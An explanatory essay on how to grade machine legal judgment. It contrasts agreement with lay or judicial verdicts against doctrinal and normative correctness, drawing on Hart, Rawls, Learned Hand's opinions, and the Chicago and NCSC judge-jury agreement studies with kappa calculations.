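# Testing Machine Legal Judgment: Agreement with Human Verdicts or Normative Correctness

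## Legal standards, who applies them, and what a test needs

Machine legal judgment is the use of a computer program to decide how the law applies to particular facts. Most of these programs are now large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. Researchers test them on cases that people have also decided. Such tests are easy to mark where the law is exact, but much of it is not. American courts ask whether a driver used "reasonable care", or whether an applicant for citizenship has "good moral character", and no legislature has written out the answers. To test whether a machine applies such phrases well, researchers must first decide what to compare its answers with.

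### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a legal norm a rule when it settles most cases in advance. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, because a court needs to know little more than how fast the driver went. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because it leaves its content to whoever applies it. The court has to consider the rain, the traffic and perhaps the reason for the hurry, then decide whether the speed was reasonable.

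The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, traced legislatures' choice of the vaguer form to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they do not fully know what they want until an actual case forces them to choose. A flat rule still works for killing, because very little outweighs a life and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few. The right amount of care is harder to fix in advance. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is no burden to a driver, Hart noted, unless the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. So the law demands reasonable care, by which he meant precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what that required of them.

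Rules and standards differ in degree. Hart's ban on vehicles in a park is a rule, but it leaves doubt about a child's electric toy car. Standards also have plain cases. For example, nobody thinks a monopolist's price is "fair" if it holds the public to ransom. A machine that gets only the plain cases right has shown that it can use the words, but not that it can decide the hard cases in between. What a standard requires also changes over time. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a casebook, describes reasonable care as a judgment in hindsight that can change with society and technology, so jury verdicts from 1950 would make a poor answer key for a test about drivers today.

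### Juries, trial judges and appellate courts

In the United States, as in other common-law countries, much of the law grows out of court decisions. Three groups help apply a legal standard, and the first is the jury. *Railroad Co. v. Stout* (1874) concerned six-year-old Henry Stout, who was hurt on a railroad turntable, a rotating platform for turning locomotives, that stood in the open near a small settlement. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even where nobody disputes the facts, the jury should decide if "different minds may honestly draw different conclusions" from them. Jurors therefore decide both what happened and whether it amounts to carelessness. The principle has lasted. Steenson (2023) quotes a nearly identical statement from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of accident law.

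Courts justify this by what jurors know. In an old railroad-crossing case, *Richmond Danville Railroad v. Howard*, the court refused to let a judge tell jurors what a prudent man would do, because in the eyes of the law "the jury know it better than the court". The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea in *Hana Financial, Inc. v. Hana Bank* (2015). Two financial companies were fighting over a trademark, and the outcome depended on whether consumers would take an older name and a newer one for the same mark. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that when the question is how an ordinary person would assess something, a jury should generally answer it. The losing company complained that juries are unpredictable. Sotomayor replied that another jury might decide the same case differently, but that this had never stopped courts from using juries, and that judges deciding how reasonable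 people behave face uncertainty too.

The trial judge explains the standard to the jury and can decide the case without it when the evidence supports only one answer. If the parties waive a jury, the judge applies the standard alone. Appellate judges have a narrower job. In *Schulz v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1956), a widow sued over the death of her husband, whose employer had sent him to work on dark, icy boats with too few men. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether fair-minded people could find the employer negligent, rather than whether the justices themselves would have. An appellate court thus checks whether a verdict falls within a permissible range, the set of verdicts it would let stand on the same evidence. Two opposite verdicts may both fall within that range.

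### One collision, four measures

In an invented case, a delivery van is travelling at 25 miles an hour, a little under the limit, on a foggy evening. A man in a dark coat steps out from between parked cars, looking at his phone, and the van breaks his leg. His losses come to $40,000. The accident happens in one of the few American states where a victim whose own carelessness contributed to the injury recovers nothing. How much should the delivery company pay?

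A researcher could put the question to people without legal training, such as real jurors, mock jurors or survey respondents. Their decisions are lay verdicts. If 70 out of 100 think the driver was careless and the man was not, then by this measure the company pays the full $40,000.

The researcher could also ask judges. Suppose seven out of ten trial judges think the man should have looked up. By their measure, the company pays nothing.

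A third measure is doctrine, meaning what statutes, precedent and appellate courts require. Reasonable people could differ about the driver and about the man, so an appellate court would uphold either of those two verdicts. It would strike down a verdict that split the bill, because that state's law does not allow it.

Another standard is justice, meaning the decision that ought to be reached, whatever people or courts decide. One can argue with some force that both parties were careless and that each should bear $20,000, which is the only answer that doctrine rules out.

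If a machine orders the company to pay everything, it agrees with most lay people, disagrees with most judges and stays within the law. If the argument for splitting the loss is sound, the result is also unjust. A machine that ordered the company to pay half would disagree with most people in both groups and depart from the law, but it might be the only decider to reach a just result.

The first two measures are practical because anyone can count votes. But if lay people divide 70 to 30, test designers must still decide whether a good machine should give the majority's answer every time or side with the minority in three runs out of ten. Testing against doctrine requires legal analysis, and testing against justice requires an argument that other people may reject.

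### Final decisions and infallible ones

One objection to grading a machine by verdicts is that verdicts can be wrong, even when they are final. Hart used a game to answer the old claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is, and that a court with the last word therefore cannot be mistaken. At first the players keep their own score by applying the scoring rule. Later they appoint an official scorer, whose rulings nobody may challenge. It is then true that "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that no other count affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. If a drunk scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling is final but wrong.

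Hart then imagined a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. Players in this game can only predict what the scorer will decide. In the ordinary game, by contrast, a player who calls out the score is applying the scoring rule unofficially, and if the scorer disagrees, it would be odd to say that the player had made a false prediction.

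Grading a machine only by whether it matches human verdicts treats it like a player in scorer's discretion, a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. That is fair if, as the constitutive view holds, a legal standard has no content beyond how juries apply it. If the law is more like an ordinary game, whose rules a scorer can misapply, a machine that disagrees with the jury may have applied the standard better than the jury did.

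Hart thought that law was like the ordinary game. But his argument relies on a core of settled meaning that the scorer is not free to abandon, and an open standard has a small core. He conceded that in doubtful cases the most anyone can usefully offer is often a guarded prediction of what the courts will do. His distinction explains why a jury errs if it excuses a drunk driver who mounts the pavement, but it helps much less with the case of the van in the fog.

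A decision can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on what judges do when they pronounce someone guilty, cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's remark that even when a judge reaches a verdict properly and in good faith, one can still ask whether it was just or fair. Hart's scorer is answerable to the rules of the game, but Austin's question applies to the rules too, and that is the reason to measure doctrine and justice separately.

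Baseball has meanwhile acquired a mechanical umpire. The law professor Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, discusses a radar system that calls balls and strikes in the top minor league. Human umpires get about 8% of those calls wrong, and even opponents of the system concede that it is more accurate. Hasday explains this consensus with a formula. Out of 100 pitches, let A be the number that are clear and B the number on which careful umpires could still disagree. Let C be the human error rate on the clear pitches and D the machine's. Everyone can accept that the machine is more accurate if

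A × (C − D) > B

because the machine then comes out ahead even if it does worse than the human on every disputable pitch. With 95 clear pitches, a human error rate of 8% and a machine error rate of zero, the machine saves 7.6 mistakes, more than the 5 disputable pitches could cost it.

Lawsuits rarely look like that, because lawyers choose which cases to bring, and the ones that reach a judge are much more likely than a random dispute to be doubtful. If 60 out of 100 cases are disputable, the machine can prevent at most 40 mistakes, so no improvement on the clear cases will satisfy the formula. Hasday's main alternative for such cases is to score a machine by how often it matches appellate judges. This is the second measure again, with the added assumption that higher judges are more often right.

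### Whether a right answer exists apart from the trial

The American philosopher Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three kinds of procedure by whether a right result exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. Perfect procedural justice, which he thought rare, meets both conditions. For example, when several people share a cake and the person who cuts it takes the last piece, equal slices are the independently fair result and the method is sure to produce them. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result exists apart from the trial, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of procedures always reaches it. Gambling is pure procedural justice. If the bets are fair and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair, and there is no independent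 standard to check it against.

Rawls also held that in pure procedural justice, someone must actually carry out the procedure. A distribution of money does not become fair because a series of fair bets could have produced it. So if a jury trial is pure procedural justice, as fair gambling is, a machine that forecast every verdict perfectly would still not provide the fairness that a trial provides, because no trial would have taken place. If a jury trial is imperfect procedural justice, the verdict is evidence about an answer that exists independently of the trial, and a machine could in principle find that answer more often than jurors do.

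Morss (2004), in *Crime Stories*, argued against Rawls that criminal trials are like gambling in that the outcome is correct if the procedure is correct, and nobody can grade it from outside the process. On this view, journalists and citizens may look for other kinds of truth about the event, but these are separate from the court's truth. This is hard to accept where guilt depends on a fact such as who fired the gun. If DNA later shows that a properly convicted man was in another city, most people will say that the verdict was wrong, and mean it literally.

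The view that a trial is pure procedural justice is more plausible when the facts are agreed and only the standard is in dispute. No experiment can show whether 25 miles an hour was too fast for that fog. But suppose the jurors followed every step correctly and found against the driver because they disliked his accent. Someone who holds this view has to say either that the verdict was correct or that biased jurors had not really followed the procedure. The second answer is more attractive, but it builds a good deal of justice into the meaning of "procedure".

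All four measures compare outcomes, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that outcomes can never be enough. The paper describes an imaginary creature that predicts, word for word, every judgment a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. If asked why Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, the creature can only cite those patterns. They explain why the judgment came out as it did, but they don't give Tom the justification a judge owes him for making him pay.

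The objection assumes that a program working by correlation cannot give reasons in the required sense, even when it writes out an argument and defends it. Many people would dispute that. The objection also has less force against a machine juror than against a machine judge, because jurors ordinarily give a verdict without explaining it.

### Counting agreement

The simplest way to compare a machine with a human decider is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same answer, but it can mislead badly. If a judge convicts in 90 trials out of 100, a machine that answers "guilty" every time without looking at the evidence will agree with the judge in 90% of the trials.

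Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to be expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two deciders' shares for each possible answer and adding the products. The judge convicts 90% of the time and the machine 100%, so the product is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 for convictions and 0.10 × 0 = 0 for acquittals. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative figure means worse than chance.

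Three hypothetical machines that each agree with the judge in 90 of 100 trials show how much the two figures can differ.

| Machine | Judge convicts | Machine convicts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always convicts | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence, most defendants guilty | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Weighs the evidence, half the defendants guilty | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

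The last two machines each differ from the judge in ten trials, but one scores almost twice as high as the other because its trials were more evenly divided between convictions and acquittals. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* traces it to how the formula treats chance. Two experts who both convict often may do so because they both recognise that most of the defendants are guilty, and kappa gives them no credit for this. The formula also assumes that raters are always guessing, which is not how people decide cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that, because of such skew, kappas from different studies cannot be compared reliably. A kappa is informative only alongside the share of convictions in the cases used to calculate it.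 Swapping the judge and the machine leaves kappa unchanged, so a low kappa does not show which of them made the mistakes.

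## Two opinions by Learned Hand on custom and popular conscience

Learned Hand was a judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and some neighbouring states. In a 1932 negligence case, a tug company defended itself by pointing to what other tug companies did, and Hand refused to let the trade set its own standard. Fifteen years later, a man who had killed his son applied for citizenship, and Hand held that the case had to be decided by the public's moral feelings rather than the judges' own. Together, the cases suggest that an open legal standard could be defined by what people do, what people approve, or what a court or the best moral judges require.

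### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were bound from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. The owners of the coal and of the barges sued. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, agreed with the trial judge that the barges were unfit for the voyage because they leaked and their pumps failed. The harder question was whether the tugs should have stopped at the Breakwater.

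A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. The morning forecast was for increasing winds, and one northbound master who learned its substance took his tow into the Breakwater. Three other tows followed. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong". The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios, which they owned themselves and which Hand described as partly toys, did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received a report like the evening forecast.

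The company could argue that almost nobody in the trade did better, because only one line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that common prudence is strictly "never its measure", because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. He concluded that courts must in the end say what care requires, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

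He then added that the case did not depend on his remark about universal disregard. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was "no custom at all", and the court could at least say that the owners who thought a radio necessary were right. Later courts have gone as far as the remark did. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court held that eye doctors could be negligent even though they had followed the usual practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. In 1998 a Vermont court cited that decision alongside the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932).

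Hand's reasons for requiring a radio were practical. A set cost little, worked reliably if somebody maintained it, and brought in forecasts twice a day. Tugs with half a mile of heavy barges behind them could hardly manoeuvre, and they had no other way to learn of some dangers. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, he put this kind of reasoning into algebra. A defendant is negligent if

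B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a radio costs $50 a year and that each year it spares one tug in 200 a loss of $20,000. Then P × L is $100, and a tug owner who does without the radio is negligent. The number of rival tugs that carry one does not enter the sum. The legal scholar Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, treats the formula as a well-known version of the theory that reasonable care is whatever maximises welfare.

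Hand still treated conduct as evidence. He gave great weight to the four tows that took shelter, remarking that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts, "confirmed by their own conduct at the time". Those masters had a forecast to act on and their own barges at stake. The owners who left radios to their crews may never have considered whether to supply them. Common practice is good evidence of reasonable care only when the people who follow it have weighed the risk rather than merely got used to it.

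### The father who applied for citizenship

Louis Repouille, an elevator operator in New York, came from the Dutch West Indies and had five children. His 13-year-old son Raymond had suffered a brain injury at birth. Raymond could not see or speak, and he spent his life in a small crib. Repouille killed the boy with chloroform on 12 October 1939, while his wife was out shopping.

Prosecutors charged Repouille with first-degree manslaughter. The law professor Valdez (2025) reports in *What the "Good Moral Character" Test Reveals About Eugenics in Immigration Law* that the jury took less than an hour to reach a verdict. It convicted him only of second-degree manslaughter, a crime that presupposes the killing was not deliberate, and recommended the "utmost clemency". The judge told Repouille that being the boy's father had given him no right to kill his son, then gave him a suspended sentence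 of five to ten years and put him on probation.

Repouille applied for citizenship in September 1944. The law required him to show "good moral character" over the previous five years, and the killing fell within that period by about three weeks. The trial judge granted the application anyway, and the government appealed.

In *Repouille v. United States*, Hand (1947) applied a test his court had recently adopted, which asked whether the conduct would outrage "the moral feelings, now prevalent generally in this country", not whether the judges themselves approved of it. He wrote that this was hard to apply without "some national inquisition, like a Gallup poll", so he had to look for other evidence. He believed that many people of the highest virtue thought such a killing justified. Its illegality did not settle the moral question, he reasoned, because conscientious people such as the Abolitionists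 had broken laws before. The jury's verdict was "utterly absurd" on the facts, evidently because the jury wished to excuse the father, and the sentence suggested that the trial judge did not seriously disagree.

Hand contrasted this with the case of a similar offender in Massachusetts who had been imprisoned for life. He tentatively concluded that "only a minority of virtuous persons" would think such killings justifiable while they remained in private hands. Repouille lost, but Hand made clear that the killing would not bar a new application. Repouille applied again and became a citizen in April 1949.

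Hand began by asking whether the public at large would be outraged, but he ended by deciding whether virtuous people would approve. A person can think a killing wrong without being outraged by the man who did it, and the jurors seem to have felt roughly that, since they convicted Repouille and then pleaded for him. If most Americans shared their view, he passed the test as Hand first stated it and failed it as Hand applied it. A Gallup poll would not have removed this difficulty, because someone would first have had to choose which question to ask.

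Judge Jerome Frank dissented, mainly because he objected to the majority's guesswork. He pointed out that his colleagues had overruled the trial judge without showing that they knew more about public morals than the trial judge did. He was inclined to think that Congress had meant "the attitude of our ethical leaders". This would be easier to discover, and he read Hand's remarks about virtuous people as conceding that such leaders would side with Repouille. But he accepted that precedent tied the court to public opinion, so he proposed sending the case back for both sides to put reliable information about it on the record. He admitted that certainty was impossible but thought the result would be better than "sheer guessing".

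Two years later, in the Second Circuit's *Schmidt v. United States*, a language teacher from Germany appealed a finding that he lacked good moral character. Hand, writing for the court, saw no reason to think that the opinion of clergymen "would be a more reliable estimate than our own". This answers only part of Frank's argument. Hand was considering the clergy as possible predictors of public feeling, but Frank would have preferred to let ethical leaders set the standard itself, had precedent allowed it.

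### Conduct, approval and moral authority

If common conduct sets the standard, the tug company has a respectable defence, because most owners did the same. Conduct is almost useless as a standard in the citizenship case. Very few fathers kill their children, but very few people hid fugitive slaves either, so the rarity of an act doesn't show whether it is a crime or an act of courage. Conduct also doesn't explain why courts condemn things that many people do. In *Estrin v. United States* (1935), a decision Hand joined, the Second Circuit refused citizenship to a man who had committed adultery once. The judges considered it obvious that adultery offended the community's accepted moral standards.

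Public approval works better for Repouille, if only because the court had already adopted it as the test. It fits the tug case poorly because hardly anyone in 1928 can have had an opinion about tug radios, and those who did, such as tug owners and coal shippers, had a financial stake in the answer. A court could explain the forecasts and the cost of a set to ordinary people and then ask them, but they would then be deciding the case, as jurors do, rather than reporting an existing convention.

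Public feeling may also contain prejudice. Valdez notes that the court hesitated over Raymond's death but readily condemned adultery. In *Johnson v. United States* (1951), Hand observed that "people differ as much about moral conduct as they do about beauty", but he had little trouble finding against a man who had left his wife and child for a younger woman. Valdez reads *Repouille* as a product of eugenics, the movement that sought to rid the population of people it considered defective. Hand described the boy's life as lower than nearly all sentient existence and wrote of the "provocation" his father had faced. Raymond's mother told a newspaper, "I loved him", but Hand never mentioned her.

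If Valdez is right, the jury's leniency was good evidence of what people felt but not of what the standard ought to have required. Anyone who holds the constitutive view must accept the leniency as part of the meaning of "good moral character". A less drastic position would replace the jury's decision with a corrected verdict, the one lay people would reach without errors and prejudices that the law itself rejects. Because the law of homicide protected Raymond as fully as any other child, the correction would remove any sympathy that came from valuing his life less, but it could leave the jurors' pity for an exhausted father.

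That leaves the judgment of the court, or of people with moral authority. This works well for the tugs, because Hand could give reasons about price, reliability and risk, and the company could dispute each of them. In *Repouille* he said that judges had no authority to substitute their own beliefs. The difference has a legal explanation. Judges had developed the law of negligence themselves, but Congress had written the phrase "good moral character", which Hand took to mean common morality.

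Frank's ethical leaders would have had the authority that Hand disclaimed, but somebody would have had to choose them, and eminence does little to protect against prejudice. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's 1927 opinion in *Buck v. Bell*, which upheld the forced sterilisation of people whom the state of Virginia labelled mentally defective. Leaders who thought like Holmes might have treated Repouille more kindly than the general public without coming any closer to justice. Agreement with admired people is therefore different from normative correctness, which is agreement with justice.

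### Averages, ideals and mixtures

*The Reasonable Person* (Miller and Perry, 2012) argues that negligence law must define reasonable conduct either by an ethical commitment, such as welfare or equal freedom, or by an observed practice or perception. It concludes that only the ethical kind of definition is logically acceptable, though that kind faces practical problems that courts can partly overcome. It does not say which ethical commitment is correct. Because it rejects perceptions as well as practices, its argument counts against a poll on tug radios as much as against the custom of the trade.

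The criminal-law scholar Peter Westen, whom Tobia quotes, writes that "average is not the same as right or appropriate". Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court made the same point in 2014 about "the man on the Clapham omnibus", the ordinary London commuter who represents the reasonable person in English law. Evidence from actual passengers about what they would have done would be irrelevant, he wrote, because the court applies a legal standard. In *Repouille*, Frank had proposed collecting this kind of evidence.

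But a purely ethical definition gives odd results in some areas of law. In many places a defendant who kills under "reasonable provocation" is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. An ideally good person would not kill however severe the provocation, so if "reasonable" meant "ideal" nobody could use the defence. Courts deciding whether an advertisement would mislead a "reasonable consumer" also consider whether it actually misleads people, and some require a survey. Tobia uses such examples to argue for a hybrid, in which both what people do and what they should do help to determine what is reasonable. The law professor Yonathan Arbel similarly distinguishes descriptive, normative and hybrid standards. Jaeger (2021) also argues that other people's conduct helps to determine what is reasonable under current law, and that it should.

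Tobia suggests that even *The T.J. Hooper* may be partly hybrid, because Hand treated neither common practice nor ideal prudence as decisive. The opinion also supports a simpler reading, in which common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not part of what makes care reasonable. On that reading, a court that already knows the price of a radio and the size of the risk learns nothing more from how many tugs carried one, whereas on the hybrid reading that number still matters. The facts of the case cannot decide between these readings, because the trade was divided over carrying radios.

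Tobia also tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". In the first experiment, 48 online participants gave a reasonable figure for 20 quantities, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with figures for the average and the ideal that Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe had collected in an earlier study. For 17 of the 20 quantities, the reasonable figure fell between the other two. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining they were jurors, and 18 of the 20 figures fell in between. In the third, separate groups totaling 217 people estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount for 13 quantities closer to real lawsuits. For both "reasonable" and "legally reasonable", 11 of the 13 figures fell between the average and the ideal. Tobia estimated that about a third would fall there by chance.

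In a typical example, participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable delay at 10. As in this example, the ideal had more influence than the average in the third experiment. When participants in that experiment judged what was "reasonable" without the jury instructions, the average had no statistically significant effect of its own.

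These results fit Tobia's hybrid theory, but group means cannot show that any single person blends the two ideas. If 70 people out of 100 gave the ideal delay of 7 weeks and the other 30 gave the average of 17, the mean would be (70 × 7 + 30 × 17) ÷ 100 = 10 weeks, the figure Tobia found, although nobody gave that answer. If jurors are divided in this way, a machine that learns to answer "10 weeks" will match the lay average but agree with none of the jurors.

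## The Chicago jury study: judges and juries on the same trials

In the 1950s, the law professor Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel, both at the University of Chicago, set out to measure how often judges and juries agree on the same case. For their book *The American Jury* (1966), 555 judges from 47 states and the District of Columbia filled in questionnaires about 3,576 criminal trials. Each judge described the case, recorded the jury's verdict and gave the verdict he would have reached without a jury.

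### Agreement in 78 trials out of 100

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reprints the Chicago jury study's results, including the trials that ended in hung juries.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted | Jury could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Judge would have convicted | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% |

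Kalven and Zeisel simplified their table by counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals. They relied on an experienced prosecutor, who told them that about half of all hung juries had the same practical result for the defendant as an acquittal. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, calls this reasoning debatable, but later writers usually quote the resulting figures. Out of 100 trials, judge and jury both convict in 64 and both acquit in 14, so they agree in 78. The agreement rate falls to 75% if every hung jury counts as a disagreement, and rises to 80% if hung juries are excluded.

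Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement to be expected from chance, gives a less flattering picture. On the simplified figures, the judges would have convicted in 83 trials out of 100 and the juries convicted in 67, so

chance agreement = (0.83 × 0.67) + (0.17 × 0.33) = 0.612

kappa = (0.78 − 0.612) ÷ (1 − 0.612) = 0.43

A machine that always answered "guilty" would have agreed with the judges in 83 trials, five more than the juries did.

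### Sympathy in close cases

The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 of the 22 trials where they disagreed. Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges to explain the disagreements and sorted their explanations. According to Farrell and Givelber's *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010), differences over the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and the jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant for 40%. The other 6% came from facts only the judge knew, or from one side having a better lawyer.

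Kalven and Zeisel thought that evidence and feeling usually shaped verdicts together. When the evidence was clear, jurors followed it. When it was doubtful, the doubt freed them to follow their sympathies, "liberating" the jury "from the discipline of the evidence". Later writers call this the liberation hypothesis. Kalven and Zeisel described the jury's war with the law as modest and subtle.

They did not think that jurors had simply misunderstood the evidence. Judges and juries disagreed no more often in difficult cases than in easy ones, and juries spent longer on the difficult ones. *The American Jury* also assumed, according to *Jury Research in America*, that confused jurors would err in both directions, whereas these juries' errors, if they were errors, nearly always favoured acquittal. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because if most jurors trust any defendant who sounds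 sincere, their mistakes will all favour the defendant.

The evidence that close cases matter is stronger. For 1,191 of the trials, the judges also said whether the defendant's guilt or innocence was very clear or a close question. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) reports a later analysis of these answers by the statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 clear cases, or 91%, but in only 307 of the 516 close ones, or 59%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a coin flip.

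The figures do not establish why jurors in the close cases decided as they did, because every explanation came from a judge who had disagreed with them. Farrell and Givelber found reason to distrust such explanations in more recent trials, where judges had predicted the verdict. The judges were right in 86% of the trials in which they expected a conviction, but only 69% of those in which they expected an acquittal. When Farrell and Givelber used the jurors' own answers to test the liberation hypothesis, they found that factors outside the law influenced judges as well as juries, in a more complicated pattern than the hypothesis predicts.

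### The same comparison in 2000 and 2001

Those recent trials came from a study by the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation. It collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and more than 3,000 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The judges gave their own verdicts before they learned the jury's, so they could not have adjusted their answers in response. Eisenberg and colleagues compared the new figures with the old ones, again splitting the hung juries evenly. The kappas in the last row are calculated from the percentages above them.

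| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Agreement | 78% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The similarity is remarkable, given how much juries and criminal procedure had changed in between. But agreement varied widely by place. Judges and juries agreed in 89% of the trials in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Phoenix juries were harsher than judges, contrary to the usual pattern, though the numbers are tiny. They convicted six defendants whom the judge would have acquitted, and acquitted three whom the judge would have convicted. In the Bronx, 72% of the judges were white, compared with 14% of the jurors in the sampled trials, so the community a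 jury represents there may differ a good deal from the one its judges know.

Judges and jurors had both rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7, so Eisenberg and colleagues could compare how strong it had to be before each would convict. When the judge rated the evidence at 4, judges would have convicted in about 65% of cases and juries convicted in about half. At 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Judges were also more willing to convict when the comparison used the jurors' ratings instead. The complexity of the evidence or the law explained little of the difference. The most likely explanation is that juries require more proof before they find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard is open, because no statute specifies how much doubt is reasonable.

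Surveys have pointed in the opposite direction. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which 106 judges and 25 jurors put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt". On average, the judges required an 89% probability of guilt and the jurors 79%. If this small survey is typical, a machine based on the public's stated threshold would convict more readily than a judge, while one trained on actual jury verdicts would convict less readily, even though the designers of both could claim to have followed lay opinion.

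The civil trials in the Chicago project are closer than the criminal ones to the negligence cases in which courts ask about reasonable care. *Jury Research in America* reports that judges and juries also agreed in 78% of the civil trials, but that their disagreements did not favor either side. That fits the idea that the standard of proof matters, since a civil plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. It also means that a machine that imitates judges would shift criminal verdicts towards one side, but not civil verdicts.

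### Judges as the benchmark

Researchers often use such comparisons to defend juries, assuming that a jury has decided well if it decides as a judge would. Robbennolt (2005), in *Evaluating Juries by Comparison to Judges*, reviewed research on judges and jurors and found their decision-making "strikingly similar" in both real trials and simulated cases. This is reassuring about juries for anyone who trusts judges, but a critic of judges could take it as a reason to doubt juries too, since psychologists who test judges find that they fall for many of the same cognitive illusions as everyone else.

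In *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, a reply in the same journal issue, MacCoun (2005) explained that comparing judges with juries shows whether they differ, but not which of them does better. Researchers can check a radiologist's diagnosis against the tumour and a weather forecast against the rain, but trials seldom offer a similar check. If there were an independent way to find out what happened, courts would probably use it instead. MacCoun allowed a possible exception only for narrow legal technicalities, where a judge's training plainly matters.

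He was more hopeful about experiments that give judges and jurors problems with a right answer under some theory of sound inference. These can show who reasons better from evidence and is therefore more likely to identify the right person. They do not help much in deciding whether the remaining doubt is reasonable.

The argument for using judges as a benchmark is that they know the law and have seen hundreds of trials. But experience may harden them, since some have heard the same excuses for years. Judges also often know things, such as a defendant's criminal record, that the rules of evidence keep from the jury.

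### From agreement to accuracy

The agreement rate does, however, limit accuracy. If every trial has one correct verdict, then exactly one of judge and jury is wrong whenever they disagree. With 22 disagreements in 100 trials, at least 22 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the average accuracy of judge and jury cannot exceed 89%.

Every trial in which both are wrong adds two more errors, which gives the general formula:

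average accuracy = 1 − (disagreement rate ÷ 2) − rate of shared errors

An observer can count the disagreements between judge and jury but not their shared errors, because a trial in which both are wrong produces the same record as one in which both are right. In principle, both could have been wrong in all of the 78% of trials in which they agreed, which would make their average accuracy 11%. This is implausible, but the agreement rate alone does not rule it out. The 89% ceiling applies to the average, so either judges or juries could have exceeded it. If the juries were always right, the judges were right 78% of the time, and the average is still 89%.

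To get an estimate one has to assume something about the shared errors. The simplest assumption is that judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If each is right with probability p, they are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

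which gives p = 0.87, with both deciders wrong together in fewer than two trials out of 100. The equation has a second solution, 0.13, because two people who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right. Common sense has to choose between them.

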